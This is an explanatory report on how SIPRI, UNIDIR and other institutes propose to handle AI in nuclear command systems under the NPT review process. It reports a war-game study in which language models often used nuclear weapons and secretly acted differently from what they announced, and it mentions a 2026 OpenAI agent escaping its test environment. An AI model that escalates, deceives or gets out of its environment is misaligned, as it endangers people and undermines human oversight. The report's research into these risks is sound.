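# AI risk-reduction measures in the Non-Proliferation Treaty: what SIPRI, UNIDIR and other research institutes propose

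## What is the NPT review process, and how did AI come before it?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement on who may have nuclear weapons. It took effect in 1970, and its 191 members meet about every five years to review how well they are keeping to it.

Those meetings have recently begun to cover the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and transmit launch orders. Several research institutes and advocacy groups have studied this use since 2019. Some want NPT members to act on it, most often by pledging to keep nuclear weapons under human control.

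### The treaty and its bargain

The treaty counts five members, known to diplomats as the P5, as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a nuclear device before 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All other members joined as states without nuclear weapons and promised never to acquire them. In return, the P5 promised not to pass the weapons on and to work towards giving up their own. All members kept the right to civilian nuclear technology. Non-nuclear members treat these promises as linked. In the NPT Review Conference's *Working paper of the President on the Final Document* (2022), the last draft from that year's conference, they "recall" renouncing nuclear weapons in the context of a legally binding commitment by the P5 to disarm.

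The disarmament promise is in Article VI, which requires members to negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and to bring about nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice concluded unanimously that members must also complete these negotiations. Many members still cite that opinion, according to the NPT Preparatory Committee's *Chair's summary* (2024).

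Anyone who raises AI at an NPT meeting enters this dispute, because a pledge about human control is a form of risk reduction. Risk reduction measures make nuclear use less likely without necessarily cutting the number of weapons. Many members insisted at the same 2024 meeting that such measures complement disarmament and cannot replace it.

Four other nuclear-armed states are outside the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The 2022 draft would have called on the first three to join as non-nuclear states and on North Korea to return. None of the four has a vote at NPT meetings, so even a perfect P5 pledge made there would cover only five of the nine nuclear-armed states.

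### How a review works

Article VIII of the treaty provides for a Review Conference every five years. In each of the three years before it, a Preparatory Committee meets for about two weeks. In the latest cycle, the committee met in Vienna in 2023, Geneva in 2024 and New York in 2025, and the conference ran in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026.

Any member can submit a working paper, a non-binding statement or proposal that the secretariat circulates to the other members. Non-governmental institutes cannot submit working papers, but under the arrangements reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), they may attend open meetings, collect documents, hand out their own material at their own expense and address delegates at one meeting per session. An institute that wants its wording in an agreed text has to persuade a government to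 propose it.

The conference tries to end with an outcome document that every member accepts. The draft rules for 2026 allow votes on substance, but delegates must first exhaust all efforts at consensus. The president must then put off any such vote for forty-eight hours and keep trying for agreement. After that, a decision needs two-thirds of those present and voting, and they must also make up a majority of the participating states. In practice members work by consensus, which makes some sense because outvoting Russia or the United States on the handling of its own arsenal would not change how it handles that arsenal. But this also means one state can block a document, as Russia did in 2022.

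An agreed document does not amend the treaty, and members disagree about whether its commitments are legally binding, as Williams (2024) explains in *The nuclear order and emerging technologies*. But the commitments carry lasting political weight. The 2000 conference agreed thirteen steps towards disarmament, and the 2010 conference agreed a plan of sixty-four actions. In 2024 the Stockholm Initiative, a group of fourteen non-nuclear states that has put forward disarmament proposals since 2019, was still reminding the P5 that both "remain valid". This lasting weight is presumably a large part of why people want a sentence about AI in an agreed document. However, the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all failed to agree one, so the 2010 text is the most recent.

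### Command systems and the "loop"

The AI debate is mostly about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, computers and links a state uses to detect an attack, decide what to do and send orders. States keep the details secret and define the term differently. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that the US definition covers whole infrastructures for awareness, planning, decision-making and directing forces, while in China the term refers mainly to software and applications.

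The uses of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are easier to group by function. Early warning means spotting a launch, or preparations for one, from satellite, radar and intelligence data. Decision support means collecting and analysing information to give a leader a picture of events and a set of options. Targeting covers choosing what to strike and guiding the weapon towards it. Communications carry reports up to the leader and orders down to the crews. Su and colleagues find existing or potential uses of AI in all of these functions (they count communications as part of decision support). Nearly all of these uses, such as sorting radar tracks, differ from the popular picture of a computer that decides to fire.

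Discussions of human control over AI often describe a person as "in the loop" if the system cannot take a given action until they approve it, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while they watch and can stop it. Suppose a program classifies a radar track as an incoming missile. If an officer must confirm this before the alarm goes up the chain of command, the officer is in the loop. If the alarm goes up automatically and the officer has thirty seconds to cancel it, the officer is on the loop.

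The US Department of Defense wrote its version of the first definition in 2012 for weapons that select and attack targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Applying it to NC3 takes some care, because a chain of command involves many actions, and a person may approve the last one while machines handle everything before it. The nuclear-armed states have no agreed definitions of these terms, and the institutes differ on what "human control" should cover.

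### The five bodies

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), founded in 1966, is independent and publishes data, analysis and recommendations but does not run campaigns. The German Federal Foreign Office funds SIPRI's project on AI and nuclear weapons. SIPRI researchers spoke on the subject at an event during the 2026 Review Conference.

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is a research institute within the UN that informs governments but does not lobby them. It has better access than the other four because it attends the Preparatory Committee as an observer. It can also put its name to a working paper alongside states. *Working papers submitted to the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee*, a list kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, shows UNIDIR beside twenty-one governments on a paper about women, peace and security.

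The European Leadership Network (ELN) brings together former and serving European politicians, officials and officers. It holds no formal policy positions, according to a note under Schiff and Ashtakala (2026), *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore*, so recommendations in ELN publications belong to their authors. The network held two formal side events at the 2025 Preparatory Committee, according to its *Strengthening the NPT*.

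The Arms Control Association in Washington campaigns for arms control and disarmament. It also produces reference material, including a running list of what each nuclear-armed state has promised about human control.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), also in Washington, both campaigns and runs its own projects with officials and experts. Ahead of the 2022 conference, NTI (2021) drafted a set of "Joint Voluntary Commitments" on risk reduction, transparency and fissile material, which groups of states could announce by themselves or contribute to a final declaration. Some of the drafts were possible P5 statements. The commitments could give a Review Conference some result even if consensus failed.

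### From 2022 to 2025

The pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human control existed before anyone brought it to the NPT. In January 2021 a US national commission on AI recommended that key states affirm that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In June 2022 the British government pledged in its defence AI strategy to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems".

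Three days before the 2022 Review Conference opened, France, the United Kingdom and the United States introduced a version of the pledge into NPT documents in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022). They promised to keep "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing" their decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. Later texts repeatedly borrow this wording. It covers more than the decision itself, since "informing" seems to include the warning and advice that a leader receives, and "executing" the steps that follow.

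The pledge was also modest at the time. It was the seventh of nine risk-reduction measures that the three governments thought the conference could endorse. They described it as "consistent with long-standing policy", so they were announcing no change. The paper never uses the term AI, and it gives more space to Russia's war in Ukraine and Moscow's nuclear threats. Russia and China did not sign the paper.

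The conference did not take up the pledge. None of the risk-reduction commitments in the last draft of the 2022 Final Document concerns human control. They mention new technology only at the end of one sentence, which would have committed the P5 to more regular dialogue on doctrines, arsenals and the causes of tension, "as well as on the potential implications of emerging technologies". Russia blocked the document, so that commitment never took effect.

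Early in the next review cycle, in March 2023, the US official Alexandra Bell said that irresponsible use of AI to inform or support nuclear operations raised serious concerns. Williams counts the remark among American attempts to bring AI into the P5 process, the talks that the five nuclear-weapon states have held since 2009. A working group on the review process met that summer, and its chair made twenty-six recommendations. None concerned AI, but one would have asked the P5 to report on their measures against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, which could include measures on AI.

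States and the chair submitted forty-four working papers to the 2024 Preparatory Committee. None of the titles listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers submitted to the 2024 NPT Preparatory Committee* mentions AI. The chair did mention it in the summary, writing that "some States parties" wanted the P5 to do more to keep emerging technology, "such as artificial intelligence and offensive cybercapabilities", from multiplying nuclear risks. This is weak support, since the chair wrote "many" or simply "States parties" where backing was broader, and stressed that the summary was not agreed language.

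Work on AI moved faster outside the treaty. In September 2024, a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI produced a "Blueprint for Action" that repeated the 2022 wording almost unchanged. According to South Korea, sixty-three states supported it, including Pakistan, which is not a party to the NPT and so could not have been bound by an NPT document.

Two months later Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the earliest Chinese statement in the Arms Control Association's list, and China had not joined the 2022 paper. The statement is narrower than that paper because it covers only the decision, not what informs it or carries it out. No treaty backs the statement, and it provides no means of checking compliance.

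In April 2025, the fourteen states of the Stockholm Initiative submitted a working paper, *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament, arms control* (2025), to the third Preparatory Committee. Germany, the funder of SIPRI's AI–nuclear project, was one of them. The paper deals with AI as well as cyber and space technology. Alvira (2025), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, calls it the first dedicated document on the subject within the NPT. It is the only one of that session's forty-two papers with emerging technologies in its title.

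The fourteen wanted the 2026 conference to take up several measures:

- The P5 should commit, or recommit, to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- They should refrain from attacking or interfering with other states' NC3.
- Those that have not yet done so should carry out fail-safe reviews, in which a state has its own nuclear weapons and related systems examined for weaknesses.
- All members, and the P5 above all, should report regularly on what they are doing about the risks of new technology.

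The Stockholm Initiative welcomed the 2022 paper and the Biden–Xi statement in the same paragraph but did not mention that they differ in scope. Its members conceded that managing new technology supports article VI but is "not a direct implementation" of it. They gave as much space to the benefits of new technology as to its dangers. One benefit they cited was that AI could help the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, spot undeclared activity.

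Speeches at the same session went further than the papers. The African Group asked for "full and meaningful human control over nuclear weapons and their delivery systems", which covers much more than the decision to fire. Brazil worried that AI in command systems could destabilise relations between nuclear powers and contribute to the growth of arsenals, and Thailand warned of "catastrophic escalation", as Schiff and Ashtakala report. South Korea made the most practical request, recommending that the Review Conference call on all the nuclear-weapon states to endorse the Seoul wording and put it into practice.

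Alvira judges that these exchanges were superficial, partly because the P5 are reluctant to discuss their command systems in front of other states. The committee closed on 9 May 2025 without adopting any substantive recommendations, on AI or anything else. Delegates arrived in New York a year later with one working paper and a series of speeches, but no agreed text to start from.

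## Why do these institutes think AI raises the risk of nuclear war?

These institutes mainly worry that a leader who still controls the decision to launch nuclear weapons could make it based on bad information, or with too little time to check that information. SIPRI worked out much of this reasoning before large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, came into wide use.

### SIPRI's 2019–2020 project

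SIPRI spent two years on the subject, with money from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation. It held regional workshops in Sweden, China and Sri Lanka, and a joint one in New York, for AI specialists and people who work on arms control and nuclear strategy. The project produced three volumes of essays. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), the first, contains the views of fourteen Euro-Atlantic experts, and the later two cover East Asia and South Asia.

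Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) summarized the project's findings in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. They studied every nuclear-armed state except Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. All eight states had made AI a priority but had published little about using it in their nuclear forces. The report forecast that AI would enter those forces slowly because the people who run them are wary of new computers. American forces, for example, reportedly used eight-inch floppy disks to coordinate nuclear operations until 2019.

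They gave a mixed answer on whether AI raises the risk. They asked how AI would affect strategic stability, meaning a situation in which no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up its nuclear force. If a dominant state improves its forces with AI, a weaker rival may doubt that it could still retaliate after an attack, though the same tools may also help the weaker state narrow the gap. AI could also undermine stability before the technology works, since a state may react to what it believes a rival's AI will one day do.

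Boulanin and colleagues found it "hard to imagine how AI technology alone could be the determining trigger" for nuclear use, and gave at least as much weight to political tension and poor communication. Co-author Petr Topychkanov warned in a SIPRI press release against both overestimating the danger and doing nothing.

### What has changed since 2020

Evidence that nuclear forces use AI is now better but still thin. In March 2026 the commander of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told a congressional committee that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, quotes this in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a speech to an assembly of Nobel laureates. The commander was talking about interpreting large streams of data. That could include many tasks, and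 outsiders can't tell from it whether AI helps to judge that an attack is under way.

Russia's position is similarly vague and leaves open the possibility of later replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Su and colleagues, the head of its Strategic Rocket Forces called such a replacement "currently impractical" because the force has not fully studied even the AI it is introducing for routine operations.

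SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) widened the institute's focus. It looked mainly at AI outside nuclear systems, on the grounds that ordinary military AI can also shorten the time leaders have in a crisis. Some governments share the concern. Thirty-one states submitted views on military AI for a 2025 report by the UN Secretary-General, which lists challenges including miscalculation, unintended escalation and less time for targeting decisions (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026).

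### Errors in warning and advice

Su and colleagues describe three routes from AI to nuclear escalation. In one, software inside NC3 reports an attack that isn't happening (a false positive) or misses one that is (a false negative). A system tuned to miss fewer attacks will usually raise more false alarms. Fear of missing a stealthy strike can also lead a state to automate more of its warning system.

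Two problems with current AI make such errors harder to deal with. It is often difficult to trace how a model reached its conclusion, so an officer with only a few minutes may have no way to check it. Developers also have little real data for training a model to handle a nuclear crisis, because there have been few such crises. Su and colleagues think this shortage pushes developers towards large language models, whose advice under pressure many experts doubt. An adversary could also tamper with the training data, and the model's opacity would help to hide the damage.

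Kimball warns that AI could also shape how a president responds to an alarm. With little time to act, the president might receive a list of possible strikes that an algorithm has drawn up. A president who picks one is formally "in the loop", even though the software chose the options. Kimball also warns of automation bias, the tendency of people under stress to trust a computer's advice over their own judgement. SIPRI's 2025 paper argues that advice nobody can explain can also tilt a decision-maker towards acting.

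### How much does a human check add?

A calculation with invented numbers shows why automation bias matters so much here. Suppose a warning system checks successive periods of time for an attack, and 1 period in 100,000 contains one. The system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the periods without one.

Over 100,000 windows, the system will produce, on average, 0.99 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 1% of alarms will be real (0.99 divided by 100.99). An officer who has heard that the system is "99% accurate" might easily assume that 99% of alarms are real. Real attacks are presumably much rarer than 1 window in 100,000, which would make the share of real alarms even lower.

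The table adds a human check. It assumes, generously, that the officer never rejects a real alarm.

| Arrangement | False alarms passed on | Real alarms passed on | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human check | 100 | 0.99 | 1% |
| Officer rejects 5% of false alarms | 95 | 0.99 | 1% |
| Officer rejects 95% of false alarms | 5 | 0.99 | 17% |
| No officer, but a second, independent sensor must agree | 0.1 | 0.98 | 91% |

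Having an officer approve every alarm barely reduces the risk of error if the officer nearly always believes the machine. A sceptical officer reduces it considerably. A second sensor with the same error rates as the first reduces it most, but only if the two sensors' mistakes are unrelated.

AI could weaken that independence if one model merges all the sensor data into a single picture. Kimball cites a warning from Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, that such merging "may create false confidence" in the information that reaches leaders.

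### The false alarms of 1979 to 1983

Real warning systems have failed in this way, as Boulanin and colleagues recount. In November 1979, screens in American command posts showed a massive Soviet strike because a software simulation had got into the live display. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced another false warning, with a missile count that kept changing. Both times, crews went on alert, and officers then checked the raw data and found no sign of an attack.

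The third and best-known case began shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported five missiles on their way from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge, cross-checked the report with his team but could not determine whether it was real. He told his superiors it was a false alarm because he knew the system's technical limits and reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

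These cases are good evidence that warning systems fail in ways their designers did not foresee, and that a sceptical person can catch the failure. They are weaker evidence about AI, because the failures came from a misplaced simulation, a faulty chip and a crude satellite system, none of which involved machine learning. The cases also can't show how often a less sceptical officer would have passed the alarm on.

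Petrov doubted the warning system partly because he knew it was unreliable. Operators might not have the same doubt about an AI system with a long record of being right. Petrov's job was also to report an attack, not to order a response, so a pledge that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons would not have kept a human in his role.

### Fear of losing the ability to retaliate

In the second route, AI can raise the risk even when all the software works correctly. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that it could still strike back after being hit. States protect that ability by hiding their weapons, above all in submarines, and by moving missiles on trucks. AI that searches sensor data well enough could make these submarines and missiles easier to find.

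Researchers in several countries take seriously the prospect that submarines and mobile missile launchers will become easier to find. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, that lists AI among several technologies that might expose US submarines. The report argues for road-mobile missiles as insurance. Work at Tsinghua University in Beijing describes growing worry in China and Russia that better American tracking will threaten their mobile launchers.

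A state with this fear can build more weapons or spread them out. It can also adopt launch on warning, firing its missiles after sensors report an attack but before the incoming warheads explode. The United States keeps this option, and American officials say that China may be moving towards it. Launch on warning protects missiles that might otherwise be lost, but it also lets a false alarm start a war. A state that adopts it out of fear of a rival's AI then depends more on its own warning software.

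Su and colleagues find no direct link yet between AI and any state's efforts to launch on warning, though several states have looked into using AI for early warning. The fear is better documented than the capability, but fear alone may be enough to make a state change its posture.

### Conventional and cyber weapons

The third route begins with an attack that the attacker doesn't intend to affect nuclear weapons. Many military systems serve both nuclear and non-nuclear purposes, which specialists call entanglement. American early-warning satellites watch for both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. SIPRI's 2025 paper gives the example of an AI-assisted cyberattack on a satellite that supports both nuclear and non-nuclear operations. The victim might respond as though the attack were an attempt to disarm its nuclear force.

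Some nuclear doctrines allow a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". In 2024, Russia revised its doctrine on using nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear state that attacks it with a nuclear-armed state's support.

Kimball thinks the Pentagon's plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command networks will make this worse. An adversary that hacks the conventional side could appear to be attacking the nuclear side. Kimball also sees a risk of accidental nuclear use if someone misconfigures software meant mainly for conventional operations.

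This route has the most recent examples. Su and colleagues report that in 2024 and 2025 Ukraine used AI-guided drones to damage Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which have AI-based guidance, at a Pakistani air base near nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

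It is unclear how much AI mattered in the Indian case. BrahMos is supersonic and the two countries are neighbours, so the warning time would have been very short even without AI. Neither episode led to nuclear use, but they show that states, including one without nuclear weapons, will hit targets that matter to a nuclear force. A P5 promise about human control of nuclear weapons would not prevent such strikes.

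### Experts and simulations

Much of the remaining evidence is expert opinion. SIPRI's workshops are useful for finding out which scenarios specialists from rival countries consider plausible, but they don't establish how probable those scenarios are. Participants from all the regions were uneasy about fully automating nuclear command. Boulanin and colleagues described their conclusions as informed speculation and thought it too early to determine AI's net effect.

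In 2024 Rivera and colleagues ran simulations that put several language models into simplified conflict scenarios, and found that the models tended to escalate. Su and colleagues write that language models have contributed to escalation or nuclear use in "multiple studies and war games", but they cite only Rivera's study for this claim.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a larger test with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The thirty options ranged from complete surrender to all-out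 nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced was told that this was an accident.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller ones meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when an accident escalated a move that was already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

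GPT-5.2's results are most relevant to the institutes' worry about time pressure. The model used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne concedes that the deadline games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

The study is a good reason not to assume that a language model will be cautious in a crisis, but it is weaker evidence about the risk of war. No humans played the same games, so we can't compare the models' behavior with how people would have acted under those rules, and the games were contests that one side had to win. The models also played heads of state, whereas the institutes mostly worry about software that advises them. Payne did not test how a real leader would treat an aggressive recommendation.

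### The case that AI could reduce the risk

Boulanin and colleagues also describe ways AI could reduce the risk of nuclear war. Faster and more reliable warning would give leaders better information and more time to act on it. The United States and the Soviet Union automated radar warning during the Cold War for the same reason. AI could also help protect command systems from cyberattack and detect failing equipment before it breaks. A state that is confident it can retaliate has less reason to fire early.

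These benefits are plausible. In the calculation above, if better software cut the false-alarm rate tenfold, the system would produce about 10 false alarms in 100,000 windows instead of 100. Modern image recognition might well have avoided Oko's mistake in 1983.

Proving that the software is that good is difficult. Engineers can use data from quiet years to estimate how often a system raises a false alarm on an ordinary day, but that data is much less useful for predicting how the system will behave in a crisis, when forces are moving and an adversary may be trying to deceive it. In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues knew of no reliable method for verifying that machine-learning systems are safe.

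The other difficulty is that people become less sceptical of better machines. The sceptical officer rejects 95% of false alarms, so 5 in 100 get through. If the improved system produces only 10 false alarms, but its good record leads the officer to reject just 5% of them, 9.5 get through. Nearly twice as many false alarms then reach the leader, even though the system is more accurate.

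## What commitments do the institutes propose, and how do they differ?

The institutes' proposals range from a one-sentence pledge that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons to a halt to putting neural networks, the technology behind most current AI, into nuclear command systems. Most of the proposals don't depend on the NPT. Authors at the ELN have asked the most of the treaty's members. SIPRI and the Arms Control Association mainly address the nuclear-armed states directly, and UNIDIR's 2026 work on the subject contains no recommendations.

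### Requests to NPT members

In 2023 Alice Saltini, then a researcher at the ELN, called for a moratorium on neural networks in critical NC3 systems until people can explain and trust what the networks produce. She wanted all nine nuclear-armed states to join but expected that to be difficult, so she suggested that the P5 start discussing the moratorium at that year's Preparatory Committee.

Her precedent was the 1992 US halt to nuclear testing, which encouraged substitutes such as computer simulation and made it easier for the United States to support a treaty banning tests. The comparison is weak on detection, because seismometers can pick up a nuclear test from another continent but nothing comparable can detect a neural network in another country's command post.

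Later that year, after workshops with experts from all of the P5, Saltini (2023) developed the idea of a moratorium further in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*. She proposed rating each AI system on the technology itself, including its transparency and reliability, and on where a state uses it. Monitoring the condition of equipment counts as low impact, analysing sensor data as moderate, suggesting courses of action in a crisis as high, and autonomous retaliation as very high. The moratorium would cover the riskiest combinations of technology and use, but she left the exact scoring to later work.

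As smaller steps, the report also recommends that the P5 explain in their national reports to NPT meetings how they manage AI risks, and that members hold sessions with companies and academics. The P5 would also try "fear mapping", in which each state tells the others which uses of AI in nuclear forces worry it most.

In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (February 2025), Saltini asked the European Union to draft an NPT working paper on AI and to fund research into thresholds for its use. The thresholds would rest on the principle that no failure of an AI system may raise the risk of catastrophe. She did not include the moratorium in her recommendations to the EU. Two months later, the Stockholm Initiative, rather than the EU, submitted a working paper.

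The other request to the treaty's members concerns fail-safe reviews, which NTI has promoted for years. In a February 2026 statement, the European Leadership Network (2026) asked the P5 to consider jointly endorsing such measures in connection with the Review Conference. This would have been easy for the P5 to accept, since a statement of support would not have committed them to any particular change.

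The Arms Control Association proposed no measures on AI for the conference. *The NPT System Hangs in the Balance* (Kimball, 2026), published just before the meeting, called instead for disarmament talks, a freeze on strategic launchers and a renewed commitment not to test nuclear weapons, among other steps.

UNIDIR's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Opatowski, 2026) catalogues a decade of official proposals in eight categories, with AI under "technological governance", and explicitly does not set out to evaluate them. The catalogue stops at the 2024 Preparatory Committee, so it omits the Stockholm Initiative's paper, but it could still help delegates see what governments have already suggested. In February 2026, UNIDIR also held an online briefing, *The nuclear–AI nexus*, on what AI could mean for disarmament, non-proliferation and civilian nuclear energy.

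### Requests to nuclear-armed states

In its 2020 report, SIPRI urged nuclear-armed states to be more open with each other about AI and to discuss limits on its use in their forces. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) propose two tiers of commitments in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. In the first, all nine nuclear-armed states would promise to keep human control over nuclear decisions. In the second, they would tell each other which systems worry them most, such as a particular part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or a type of delivery vehicle, and agree on technical red lines for those systems. The second tier is meant to be easier to update as the technology changes.

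The SIPRI researchers also suggest common methods for testing military AI and for red-teaming, in which a friendly team attacks a system to find its flaws. Allies could begin using these methods among themselves and later exchange results with others. Civilian nuclear safety has similar international standards and peer review, but the P5's non-proliferation duties limit what they can share about weapons.

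In their October 2025 report, Su and colleagues added a ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which they give as an example of a "concrete and easily achievable goal". No state is publicly known to operate such a system yet, but the ban looks harder to achieve than they suggest. Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. The researchers also think the ban might have to cover every platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a state could otherwise relabel its system as conventional. A ban that broad would cover many more weapons and probably meet many more objections.

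The same report suggests hotlines for incidents involving AI, perhaps between India and Pakistan, and national declarations explaining each state's approach to AI in nuclear forces. The UN Security Council could then endorse these commitments.

The Arms Control Association's proposals are stricter about what AI may do. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to commit, through coordinated action or a binding agreement, to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. They would build "firebreaks" into command systems so that nothing leading to nuclear use or escalation could happen without human approval. For example, AI that helps with early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority. AI would have no part in choosing targets for nuclear war plans or revising those targets during a war. States would report regularly on their AI tools and safeguards to a standing group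 of governmental experts, which could discuss further limits.

In 2026, an OpenAI agent got out of a test environment and reached outside systems, which adds some weight to the case for firebreaks. The incident shows why a developer's assurances about a model's behaviour are a poor substitute for barriers that the model can't cross. But, as Nikita Gryazin concedes in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), it doesn't show that a language model could break into nuclear command systems.

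### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review requires no agreement between rivals, because each state examines only its own weapons and command systems. NTI co-founder Sam Nunn therefore presents it as something states can do even when relations are bad.

The United States has completed a fail-safe review. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* reports that in 2022 Congress required the secretary of defense to have independent reviewers check how safe, secure and reliable American nuclear weapons and their supporting systems were. The review ended in 2024 with a briefing to Congress. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* describes workshops that NTI and its partners have run since 2023 with officials and experts from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan. That list does not include Russia, Israel or North Korea.

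AI gives reviewers more to check. NTI (2025) interviewed thirty-two experts and reported concern that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient", because AI can undermine the information people use to make decisions. Su and colleagues want reviewers to consider failures of AI models and threats to information security. Gryazin wants them to test whether someone could corrupt the data or outputs, whether it is clear who is responsible, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. Gryazin also wants states to repeat the reviews, which seems right given how much AI has changed since the American review ended in 2024.

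AI might also help with the reviews. At the 2025 Preparatory Committee, the European Leadership Network showed delegates an AI-powered simulation and an early "digital twin" (a software model of a real system) that could help reviewers look for points of failure.

The approach's weakness is that each state reviews itself. A rival may learn that a review took place, but probably not what it found or whether anyone fixed the problems.

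The table compares the main proposals. "Checkable" means that other states could confirm compliance.

| Measure | Who must act | Binding or voluntary | Checkable? | Role of the NPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider human-control declaration (SIPRI) | All nine nuclear-armed states, perhaps their allies | Voluntary | No | The P5 could reaffirm it first |
| Ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems (SIPRI) | Nuclear-armed states | Not settled | Barely, since software is invisible from outside | None specified |
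| Testing and red-teaming standards (SIPRI) | Like-minded states first | Voluntary between states, possibly binding at home | Only if states share results | Limits what the P5 can share |
| AI hotlines (SIPRI, ELN) | Pairs or groups of states | Voluntary | Yes | None needed |
| Moratorium on neural networks in NC3 (ELN) | All nine, starting with the P5 | Voluntary | No | Place to start talks |
| AI risk plans in national reports (ELN) | P5 | Voluntary | Publication yes, accuracy no | Receives the reports |
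| Human-control commitment with firebreaks and no AI targeting (Arms Control Association) | Nuclear-armed states | Either | Only with access to command systems | None specified |
| Reports to an expert body (Arms Control Association) | Nuclear-armed states | Not settled | Reporting yes, accuracy no | None specified |
| Fail-safe reviews (NTI) | Each nuclear-armed state, separately | Voluntary, though US law required one | Only what the state discloses | A joint P5 statement of support |

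### One alarm under different wordings

Suppose AI software flags an incoming attack and drafts several possible responses, and a president approves one within minutes. Whether this breaks a commitment depends heavily on the commitment's wording.

A promise of human control over the "decision to use" nuclear weapons, as in the Biden–Xi statement, would permit a president to order a launch based on a warning from software, because the president would still make the decision. SIPRI's proposed ban on autonomous nuclear weapons would also permit this, because no weapon would act by itself. So would Kimball's firebreak between warning software and launch authority, as long as a person has to act on the warning before a launch can happen.

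The 2022 wording, which covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" the decision, does not make clear how much human review is enough. The alarm and the menu both inform the president, and both seem critical, so people must have "control and involvement" in producing each. A government could reasonably say it complied if officers checked the alarm against the raw data and planners reworked the menu, but not if the software's output went straight to the president. An officer who looks at the screen for ten seconds and passes the alarm on is certainly involved, but the text gives no way to tell whether the officer is in control.

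In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. In its report to the 2026 Review Conference, which Kimball quotes, it promises a human in the loop "for informing and executing" them. Without "all actions critical to", one person somewhere in the process might be enough to meet the commitment. The new wording may just be a shorter statement of the same policy, but a lawyer could read it as a looser one.

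A UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025 urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that command systems with AI will remain under human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The word "initiate" is unclear, because software that raises an alarm has arguably initiated a president's decision even though it didn't make it.

Two proposals would forbid at least part of the scenario. Kimball's rule against AI in nuclear targeting would forbid the menu if it includes nuclear strikes, but would allow the alarm. Saltini's original moratorium would forbid both if the software relies on neural networks, but it would not cover the simpler rule-based programs that some states have used since the Cold War. Her later report probably forbids the menu too, because it rates "suggesting courses of action during a crisis" as high impact, but this is uncertain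 because the scoring is unfinished.

Gryazin instead sets minimum conditions: leaders must know that an assessment came from AI, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it. Clear labels and good briefings could meet the first two. The president in this example would probably not meet the last, because a few minutes is too little time to question much.

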